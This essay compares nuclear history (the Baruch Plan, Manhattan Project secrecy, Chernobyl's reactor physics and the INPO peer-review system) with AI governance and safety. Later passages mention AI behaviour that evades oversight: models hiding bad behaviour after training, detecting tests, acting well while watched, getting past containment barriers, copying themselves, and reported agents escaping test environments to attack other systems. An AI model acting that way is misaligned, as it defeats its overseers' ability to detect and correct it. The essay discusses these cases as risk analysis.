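The most valuable secret was that a bomb could work. Before Hiroshima, any government that started a programme risked spending a fortune on a weapon that couldn't be built. Afterwards that risk was gone, and Stalin expanded his programme immediately. AI companies reveal the same kind of secret each time they release a product that does something new.

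Secrecy also led the Americans to make worse decisions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Groves used his access to secret information to win arguments. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to challenge him. Military planners knew so little that one plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, although the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

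A secret government project might keep its methods from a rival for a year or two. Over the same period, it might also keep legislators, outside scientists and even parts of the armed forces from noticing its mistakes, which may be the more useful warning for AI.

### From Bohr's appeal to the Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought the only way to avoid an arms race was to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, and then negotiate shared control. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Churchill was hostile and later said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe say Bohr only thought he had, and that Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

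Ord argues that Bohr's plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies had already taken most of what Bohr wanted to share. That was true, but neither Roosevelt nor Churchill knew it, and neither could have known how Stalin would respond. The episode shows that an early offer to share information may give away less than it seems to, but we don't know whether this one would have worked.

Serious planning for international control began only after Hiroshima, partly because so few people had been allowed to know about the bomb. Planning then moved quickly, and in March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Oppenheimer wrote much of the report. The authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that no single country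 could seize a decisive advantage if the system broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so it depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and rewrote its plan. On 14 June he told the United Nations delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

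| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous nuclear work | UN authority owns and runs it | UN authority owns or manages it; private firms keep mining and refining | States keep it but may not make or use bombs |
| Violations | Openness and shared ownership expose them early | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes its own offenders; veto stays |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Kept until a late stage | Destroyed within three months |

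The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first reveal its uranium and nuclear facilities while the United States kept making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union would have to show the only two cards it held before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. In the December vote, ten countries supported the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

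American confidence had already collapsed. By mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, officials on both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the superpowers' combined arsenals passed 10,000 warheads in 1959.

### What the failure teaches about AI agreements

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the talks got as far as they did, since a country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon was seriously discussing giving it to an international body. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, a recent and terrible war, and scientists whom the public admired. They also note that two of the officials who promoted control were about to leave office and had little to lose, and they suggest looking for such people in future.

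This supports the common claim that a shock can briefly widen what is politically possible, though it is only one case, as they stress, and it came after a world war. The need for preparation is a more dependable lesson. People who wanted international control had about ten months, and they spent much of that time explaining basic physics to officials and working out their own position. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee also counted on "denaturing" uranium so that it could fuel power stations but not bombs, which proved unworkable. Anyone who hopes to use a similar opening for AI should draft the agreement and test its technical assumptions before it comes.

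A second claim is that a rival will reject any plan that preserves the other side's lead. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and who expect rivals to view similar AI proposals the same way. The reasoning is plausible, but the Soviet rejection in 1946 is weak evidence for it, because a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

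The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a well-known counterexample. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without them, and almost every country has joined. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. So the claim holds only for a country that wants and expects to catch up. Such a country will refuse a treaty that keeps it behind, but others may accept one in exchange for something else. If China expected to catch up in AI, a proposal to freeze development while American companies were ahead would put it in the position of the Soviet Union in 1946.

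*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure of international control on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls the power they would be giving up largely symbolic. But Stalin stood to lose more than symbolic power, because inspectors would have shown the United States where to find Soviet nuclear plants while it alone had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe identify this as a basic obstacle to arms control, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. AI inspections could raise the same problem if checking a training run also revealed trade secrets, military uses or the location of important computers.

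Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) makes the more modest claim that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single global monopoly. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The agency's survival is some evidence for the paper's claim, though the superpowers built most of their warheads after it was founded.

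### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Others use the same history to argue for racing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. A year later President Trump created the Genesis Mission by an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. In practice the mission is closer to a shared research facility, because the order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI can speed up scientific work.

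The case for such a project is that the Manhattan Project worked. With a clear goal, competent managers and enough money to try several methods at once, the United States built an atomic bomb in three years, which no other country managed during the war. If a hostile government were close to a decisive AI system, many people would want their own government to respond the same way.

But AI companies already commit a larger share of national output than the Manhattan Project did, as Chan and colleagues point out. A government project would mainly add secrecy, central control and faster access to electricity and land, rather than money. Groves also knew what success would look like, whereas no single event would mark the achievement of general intelligence, so an AI project could keep changing its goal.

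The commission's proposal also depends on China running a comparable race, or being likely to start one. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for assuming this without evidence. A declared American crash programme might even prompt China to start racing. Ord says that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, and the American bomb did far more to accelerate the Soviet one.

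### Borrowing nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, rejects an AI Manhattan Project because rivals would act to stop one country from pursuing permanent dominance. It instead proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would be discouraged from trying to reach superintelligence alone because it would know that others could respond by sabotaging its data centres.

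The name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, but the resemblance is loose. Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from using weapons they already have, while the AI version would discourage them from building an AI system. Its closest nuclear precedents are therefore attacks on unfinished programmes, such as the sabotage of the Norwegian heavy-water plant. That sabotage worked in the narrow sense that it denied Germany a material it needed, but the Allies were already at war with Germany, so they didn't risk starting a war by attacking the plant.

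The years of the American monopoly are a better test. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and according to one listener the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for such an attack in a speech. Zaidi and Dafoe say it never happened because Americans were tired of war, had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, did not know where the important Soviet targets were, and wrongly believed they had plenty of time.

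A threat of sabotage works only if each side can see how far the other has got. Large data centres are easier to find than Soviet laboratories were, but satellite images can't show what a data centre is training, and destroying the building where a model was made doesn't destroy copies held elsewhere. There is also no agreed point at which an ordinary commercial system becomes an attempt at superintelligence. If governments disagree about where that point lies, the threat could start the war it was intended to prevent.

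Diminishing returns also helped nuclear deterrence, because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little security from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop bringing much advantage. If there is no such point, each side will keep wanting to get ahead, and the balance may never become stable.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that these differences make it nearly useless. The most important difference is that a state owned the Manhattan Project, while private companies lead AI development. Truman could have ordered Groves to stop. A government that wants to stop AI development has to legislate, pay companies or take them over, and the companies can lobby against any of these. But companies are subject to courts and regulators in a way that a secret army project was not.

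AI is also a general-purpose technology. In 1946 almost nobody earned a living from nuclear energy, so the United Nations could have taken over the whole industry without much economic damage. People now use AI throughout the economy, so a ban on "dangerous" work would have to distinguish that work from the development of ordinary products. The hopes for denaturing show that a technical solution to this problem can be tempting and that a plan that depends on one can fail badly.

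Physical control is also weaker for AI. Uranium must be mined, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but this did not stop the Soviet Union, which found other sources. Advanced chips are the nearest AI equivalent, and several of the proposals that Hatz reviews would control who can buy them. Because chips are scarce and hard to make, this may work for a time, but it limits only who can train and run large systems. It can't recall a model that someone has already copied.

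In 1946, everyone knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale, and no event has settled the question. This uncertainty makes a strict agreement harder to reach, and it makes each side more likely to suspect that the other's safety proposals are a trick to slow it down.

The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue after Trump and Xi Jinping met. Washington also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November, though the two governments do not yet use the same name for the talks. China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, they have announced a way to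 communicate, which is much less than any of the 1946 plans proposed. Neither side has to reveal its facilities first, a step the Soviet Union would not take.

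## Chernobyl: how a reactor ran away and why its operators did not expect it

The ministry that ran the Soviet bomb programme also designed the reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at the fourth reactor pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart. Its designers had known for more than two years that pressing the button could briefly speed up the chain reaction, but the operating instructions did not mention this.

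The fullest account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Engineers call it INSAG-7, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which reconstructed the times and power levels of the accident.

### How steam sped up the reaction

The reactor was a Soviet type called the RBMK. Like Chicago Pile-1, it used graphite to slow neutrons. Water flowed up through tubes in the graphite to carry off the heat, and partly boiled on the way. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, while the graphite went on slowing neutrons as before, so the reaction sped up and made still more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, after their word for the steam bubbles. In reactors that rely on water to slow the neutrons, extra steam usually weakens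 the reaction.

The effect changed over a reactor's life. A new core contained extra neutron absorbers, and steam slightly reduced the reaction. As the fuel aged, operators removed the absorbers to get more energy out of it, and the void coefficient rose. With the uranium-235 figures used earlier, a reactor becomes prompt critical when k reaches 1.0065, and delayed neutrons no longer slow the reaction's growth. Turning all the water in an older core to steam would have raised k from 1 to about 1.03, four to five times the increase needed. The designers, however, had calculated that a complete loss of water would shut the reactor down.

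At normal power, the fuel counteracted the effect of the steam. It absorbed more neutrons as it got hotter, so a rise in power tended to correct itself. On the night of the accident, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the void coefficient was large enough to outweigh every other influence.

The operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods, most of which they lowered from above. They had to keep a reserve in the core, measured in standard rods. With fewer than 26 they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and with fewer than 15 they had to shut the reactor down. They believed the reserve was for spreading the power evenly through the core, which was seven metres high and nearly twelve metres across. They didn't know that a low reserve also strengthened the steam feedback. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from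 the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

### The test and the fall in power

The accident happened during a safety test. If the station lost its outside electricity supply, the pumps that cooled the reactor would lose power too. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could power the pumps for a while as it slowed down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the aim was to shorten the time the pumps would be without power. The station should have run this test before the reactor entered service in December 1983. Tests on the neighbouring reactor in 1982 had shown that the turbine's output fell too quickly, and engineers had been trying to improve it since.

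Full power was 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat.

| Time | Power (MW) | Rods in reserve | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 | 31 | Operators start reducing power |
| 03:47 | 1,600 | – | Reactor reaches half power |
| 07:10 | 1,500 | 13.2 | Reserve falls below the limit of 15 |
| 14:00 | about half | – | Kiev grid controller asks for a delay |
| 15:20 | about half | 16.8 | Reactor still supplying the grid |
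| 23:10 | about half | 26 | Power reduction resumes |
| 26 April, 00:28 | 500, then 30 | – | Power collapses |
| 01:03 | 200 | below 15 | Power steadies |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | 8 | Last full set of readings |
| 01:23:04 | 200 | – | Test begins |
| 01:23:40 | about 200 | – | Operator presses shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | above 530 | – | Power alarms sound |
| 01:23:49 | – | – | Signal of a burst fuel tube |

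The reserve varied because of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well. Most of it forms several hours after fission, when another fission product decays. In a reactor at steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it appears. If the power drops, fewer neutrons destroy the xenon, but it keeps forming from the earlier fissions. The extra xenon lowers k, so the operators have to pull out rods to keep the reactor running.

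The xenon probably came more from the fall in power after midnight than from the delay that the Kiev controller requested. People often blame the delay, but the recorded reserve rose from about 17 rods to 26 during it. At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped from 500 MW to 30 MW, about 1% of full power. Nobody has established why. Xenon continued to build up, and the operators withdrew more and more rods to bring the power back. They reached only 200 MW, although the test plan called for 700 MW.

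They decided to go ahead anyway. At that power the detectors inside the core were of little use, and the operators had to rely mainly on experience and intuition. They also had eight pumps running instead of the usual six. The extra flow left almost no steam in the core, and the water entered it only about 3°C below boiling point. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of new steam near the bottom of the core.

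### What the shutdown button did

The test began when the operators cut off steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, so did four of the eight pumps, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10–15%. The instruments recorded no power surge before the operator pressed the shutdown button, although many accounts describe one. Shteynberg's commission found nothing in those seconds that required anyone to intervene. It could not discover why he pressed the button, but he may simply have been ending the test.

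Each rod had an absorbing section with about 4.5 metres of graphite, often misleadingly called a "tip", hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod, so that raising it had a larger effect. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up.

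This would have mattered little with one rod, but that night nearly all the rods were fully raised, and they started down together. The core was also so large, and had so much xenon across its middle, that its upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. The reaction climbed in the lower half while absorbers were entering the upper half.

The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to later calculations, the button's early effect depended heavily on how many rods were in reserve. With about 30, it would have cut the reaction strongly. With 15, the permitted minimum, it would have had only a weak effect in the first six seconds. With seven, it would have increased the reaction for the first eight seconds. The reactor had eight, according to a calculation that engineers at another power station made after the accident.

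Steam feedback then drove the power up. By one set of calculations, 6.5 seconds after the operators pressed the button, the power was between 31 and 64 times its starting level, or roughly 6,000 to 13,000 MW, which is two to four times full power. The instruments were too slow to check this, and changing the assumed starting conditions by 20% is enough to move the result from one end of the range to the other. The fuel broke up and burst its tubes. The space around the core could withstand two tubes bursting at once, but more than two burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the rods about halfway down. With the tubes broken, water throughout the core turned to steam and strengthened the reaction again.

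INSAG considered the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but did not claim to know for certain what started the surge. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and suggested that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission rejected this because the result depended so heavily on small changes in the starting assumptions, and the institute also had an obvious interest in the answer. INSAG questioned whether the exact cause mattered, and it did not matter for deciding whether the reactor was safe to run, because a pump failure or a single burst tube could have set off an almost identical accident.

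### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube burst in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and released radioactive material. Its operators had also let the rod reserve fall well below 15. The recommendations of a ministry commission the following year show that its members understood the reactor's design was to blame. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science of the reactors, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube, and the people in charge of the other RBMK stations never learned the real cause.

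Physicists discovered the problem with the rods in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also found it during the start-up of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. Kurchatov scientists called the effect extremely dangerous and warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other stations about the problem, proposed a limit of 150 fully raised rods and promised to change the design. But he made no changes, and the limit never entered the operating instructions. The limit would have been weak anyway, because it allowed a reserve of only three to five rods.

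INSAG-7 gives several reasons why the operators heard so little. Most of the experts who knew about the rods thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Shteynberg's commission found that the reactor broke nine articles of the Soviet safety rules, but nobody had recorded the violations, so nobody had to write instructions to compensate for them. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The designers avoided automatic full shutdowns partly because the electricity grid depended on the reactors.

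Ignorance also played a part. No one had measured or calculated the void coefficient below half power. Soviet computers were poor, and adequate three-dimensional models appeared only shortly before the accident. But the designers understood enough to announce the main repairs within six weeks of the accident.

### From operator error to design

In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts told foreign colleagues that an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff had caused the accident. INSAG found this explanation plausible and based its first report on it. That report was the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. Other early accounts agreed. *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences* begins with "an almost incredible series of errors".

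On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had already offered a better explanation, in a letter to the institute's director that blamed the control rods and the void coefficient. A Soviet scientific council met twice in June and gave little weight to calculations that pointed to the reactor's design. Nobody mentioned the fault in the rods in Vienna. Western analysts proposed it independently when their models could not reproduce the power surge, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

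In INSAG-7, the panel withdrew several of its accusations. The operators had the chief engineer's permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and doing so did not affect the accident. They had run the reactor below 700 MW, but no rule forbade it at the time. They had also blocked a signal meant to shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had said this signal would have saved the reactor, but it would have sent in the same rods and might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier.

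Shteynberg's commission also described how a crew could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule. In its example, the reactor is at full power with 26 rods in reserve when an automatic system cuts the power to 200–300 MW. About an hour later, xenon could have taken the reserve below 15 rods, and shutting down could then have caused the same kind of accident. If this is right, such an accident could have happened without an improbable combination of errors. Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better or worse than staff at other Soviet stations.

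INSAG still held the operators partly responsible. They had kept the reactor running with too few rods in reserve, and when they couldn't reach 700 MW they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. The panel traced the accident to a poor "safety culture", a term it had coined in INSAG-1 for the attitudes and rules that put safety first. In 1992 it applied this criticism to Soviet designers and regulators as well as the operators.

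Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought even this was unfair. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995), he denied that the high water flow had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. A Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, so he had reason to minimise his own part. But his objection does not weaken the case against the rods. The crew took the reactor into a dangerous state, and they would have had a much better reason to avoid it if anyone had told them what pressing the shutdown button could do in that state.

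### What writers on AI take from the accident

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Chernobyl in the chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on what makes an engineering problem hard, which has an online supplement, *A Cursed Problem*. They use the accident to illustrate three difficulties: events that move too fast for people to respond, a narrow margin between safe and unsafe conditions, and a process that amplifies itself. The evidence from Chernobyl supports all three. The first fuel tubes burst within nine seconds of the shutdown button being pressed, the difference between 15 control rods and seven changed what the button did, and steam increased the reactor's power, which produced more steam.

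None of this is evidence that AI has the same properties. Each round of AI improvement now takes weeks or months, so an AI company has far longer to notice a problem than the Chernobyl operators had. The comparison is closer if AI systems take over AI research, or if the danger comes from what a single system does within a few hours.

These three difficulties don't affect what seems to be the strongest part of the comparison, which is that the RBMK was stable in the conditions engineers had measured and unstable in conditions they had not. AI developers face the same problem whenever they infer from tests how a system will behave in new conditions. The shutdown button also shows that a safety measure can make things worse in the situation that calls for it. For example, training an AI model to stop showing bad behaviour might teach it to hide that behaviour.

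In January 2025 Yudkowsky added that AI companies are worse off than Chernobyl's operators, because they lack even the rulebook and the understanding that the station had. He is probably right about understanding. Some Soviet physicists could explain why the rods were dangerous, but nobody can give a comparable explanation of when a large AI model will misbehave. He is less fair about the rulebook. Some AI companies have written rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company should handle dangerous capabilities. Chernobyl's rulebook was also a bad one, because it required operators to keep 15 rods in reserve but gave no reason, so the rule looked like a matter of convenience.

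Hendrycks and colleagues treat Chernobyl as an organisational failure, so they need only show that capable organisations sometimes ignore known faults. Leningrad and Ignalina are excellent evidence of that. We can't estimate from them how often it happens, because people study organisations that had disasters much more closely than those that quietly fixed their faults.

### How well the objections hold up

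The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced". His complaint is mainly about the use of space, since he also wanted more of the growing evidence from AI systems themselves, and it doesn't address whether the comparison is accurate. He has a point about evidence. We can learn more about AI from an agent that breaks out of its test environment than from a reactor, and there have been several such incidents since he wrote the review.

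Another objection is that AI has no equivalent of the known physics of reactors. This weakens any attempt to predict an AI runaway from Chernobyl, but it strengthens the worry about preparation. Known physics made it possible to discover the fault in the rods before it killed anyone, yet the Soviet nuclear industry still failed to act, and AI developers might not get such a warning.

Critics also point out that a melting reactor does not copy itself or deceive anyone. It can't leave the building, and the explosion at Chernobyl ended the runaway by destroying the core. An AI system that copied itself to other computers could keep running after its developers shut down the original. The reactor is the milder case in this respect, so the objection is not a reason to worry less about AI.

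The case for applying nuclear remedies to AI is weaker if an AI system can understand the barriers meant to contain it. Engineers protect a reactor with several barriers, expecting one to hold if another fails. If three barriers fail independently, each with a 1 in 100 chance, all three fail together one time in a million. An AI system that understood its barriers might look for a way through all of them, or behave well while inspectors were watching. The failures would then no longer be independent, so the probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

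The RBMK was also an unusually bad design. Most of the world's reactors do not have its combination of strong steam feedback and faulty control rods, and they have never had an accident like this one. Anyone who uses Chernobyl as a warning about AI should therefore explain why AI would resemble the RBMK and not the many reactors that correct themselves. Yudkowsky's best answer is that nuclear engineers know how to choose a self-correcting design, while AI developers don't yet know which of their designs, if any, are self-correcting.

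### Running AI companies like nuclear plants

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should work more like nuclear power stations. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In an extract in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he argued that failures become more serious as AI becomes more capable, and that companies need "something much closer to perfection the first time".

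Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presents this as a call for regulation. But the passages the article quotes are about how companies should run themselves, with layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

The nuclear industry did not get everything right the first time, however. It learned, often late, from the accidents at Leningrad, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and AI developers can use those lessons. The table matches some of the failures described in INSAG-7 with what a similar standard would require of AI developers.

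| Failure at Chernobyl | What an AI developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Nobody had analysed the reactor below half power | Test a system in all the conditions it may meet, including unlikely ones |
| The shutdown system could speed up the reaction | Show that the stop mechanism works while a system is misbehaving |
| Staff changed the test plan during the night | Stop when a run departs from its plan, and get outside approval before changing it |
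| One crew could switch off protections with jumper wires | Require two people to disable any safeguard |
| Other stations never learned the cause of the Leningrad accident | Tell every other developer about near misses and their causes |
| The regulator belonged to the designers' ministry | Give inspectors independence and the power to stop work |

Most of these duties don't require a theory of intelligence. A company can halt a run that has gone off plan without knowing exactly what is wrong. Halting the test at Chernobyl would have prevented the explosion on 26 April if the crew had had a safe way to shut down. The duty to test every condition is much harder to meet. A reactor's state depends on a manageable list of quantities, such as power, water flow and rod positions, but nobody can list every situation a general-purpose AI system might meet. Robinson adds that models are getting better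 at detecting when someone is testing them.

Other writers take the American nuclear industry's system of peer review as a model. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that owned reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from each company to inspect the others. David Victor, a professor of public policy, recommends a similar system for AI in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He distinguishes rules that punish from arrangements that help an industry learn about new risks, and credits INPO with making reactors both safer and more profitable. He discloses that he sits on INPO's advisory board.

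Victor says in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the system worked because the companies were "all hostages of each other". An accident at the worst plant could destroy public confidence in every plant. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, by Akhil Bhardwaj (October 2026), applies the same reasoning to AI. Bhardwaj argues that if one company releases a dangerous model without enough safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same, and a serious accident would damage them all. He wants the companies to organise their own oversight before that happens, but he still considers government regulation essential.

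AI companies share this risk to their reputations, but they compete more directly than power stations do. A power company in Ohio loses little by showing its methods to one in Georgia. Victor expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend out key staff or expose trade secrets. He proposes hiring engineers who already worry about AI, and sees a similar role for the evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to place inside AI companies.

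Fear of government action also helps keep companies honest in voluntary schemes, but Victor thinks the American government may no longer be able to make that threat credible. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because INPO always worked alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had legal power over every commercial reactor. If AI companies copied INPO without such a regulator, the scheme would depend on their goodwill.

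Voluntary cooperation on safety may be declining even in the nuclear industry. Every operator of an American nuclear plant used to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* cites reporting by E&E News that only one of nine new reactor companies has joined. Scott Morris, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, said these companies are trying to make money and will question anything that does not add to their profits. Many AI companies are in the same position.

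Binding rules would also have drawbacks. A power station can run for decades under one licence, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a nuclear-style review of each model would slow them a great deal. Supporters of such rules want that slowdown for the most capable systems. Opponents can point to the high cost of building reactors and ask how many useful ones never got built. Soviet officials faced a smaller version of the same choice after the Leningrad accident, when they could keep running the RBMKs as they were or pay for better rods and a faster shutdown system.

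## Do disasters make governments act? What followed Chernobyl and Covid-19

Soviet physicists found faults in the RBMK reactor design years before Chernobyl, but the authorities fixed them only after the accident. Some people who work on AI expect governments to similarly ignore its dangers until there is a disaster. They hope the first one will be a "warning shot", a limited disaster or near miss that prompts action before a much larger one.

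### A disaster as the best case

The bluntest version of this hope comes second-hand from the head of an AI company. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, repeated it in February 2026. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that the executive had told him the scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes a later conversation with Russell and adds the alternative the executive feared, which was that governments would not intervene until something bigger and irreversible happened.

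Both accounts misattribute the remark. Gilman writes that "the industry's own leadership" has concluded that regulation needs a disaster, but Russell was quoting one unnamed person. NDTV's article opens by presenting the claim as Russell's own view, whereas he wants governments to act before a disaster. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he told the news agency AFP that letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives was "a total dereliction of duty".

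The claim that only a disaster can bring regulation is also convenient for a chief executive, because it implies that there is little point in asking for regulation and the company may as well carry on. Russell, more generously, believes that the heads of the main companies want to stop racing but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Gilman reports that two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. If they meant it, governments have a good reason to impose a common limit now.

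Russell gave Gilman examples of an AI Chernobyl. A cyberattack might shut down a national power grid or freeze a country's financial system for weeks, and kill people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. An engineered virus is another possibility. By Russell's figures, Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars, while Covid-19 killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars. That is a 5,000-fold difference in deaths, so it matters a great deal which kind of disaster comes first. Unlike a blackout, which ends when engineers restore the power, a virus could keep spreading after it had done enough harm to make governments act.

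In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told *The Guardian* that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (reprinted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*). He meant a temporary failure of power or financial systems, from which people could recover, and he hoped it would make world leaders "other than Trump" pay attention. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, connects the warning to recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Those cases make a serious attack more plausible, but they are weak evidence about whether it will come by the end of 2027.

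Later that month Hinton spoke to Channel 4 News. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports his view that there is a "significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity. *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* (24 Chasa) reports that in the same interview he compared the agents' attack on Hugging Face with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and said that Chernobyl was still to come.

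His comparison weakens the case that change requires a disaster like Chernobyl. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, yet American power companies set up INPO, their peer-review institute, within nine months. A near miss was enough to change how these companies worked, but not how Soviet ministries worked, which may be the better argument for pessimism.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, worries instead that a disaster could make people abandon AI. Futurism reports that he told *The Guardian* that AI runs a real risk of a moment like the loss of the airship Hindenburg, which made airships "a dead technology from that point on". The Hindenburg burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Passenger airships did disappear, but aeroplanes were about to replace them anyway, and Britain had already ended its airship programme after a crash killed 48 people in 1930. Businesses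 that use AI have no obvious replacement for it, so they would probably keep using it after a disaster.

The unnamed executive expects a disaster to bring regulation, while Wooldridge fears that it could bring abandonment. Chernobyl brought some of each.

### How many people Chernobyl killed

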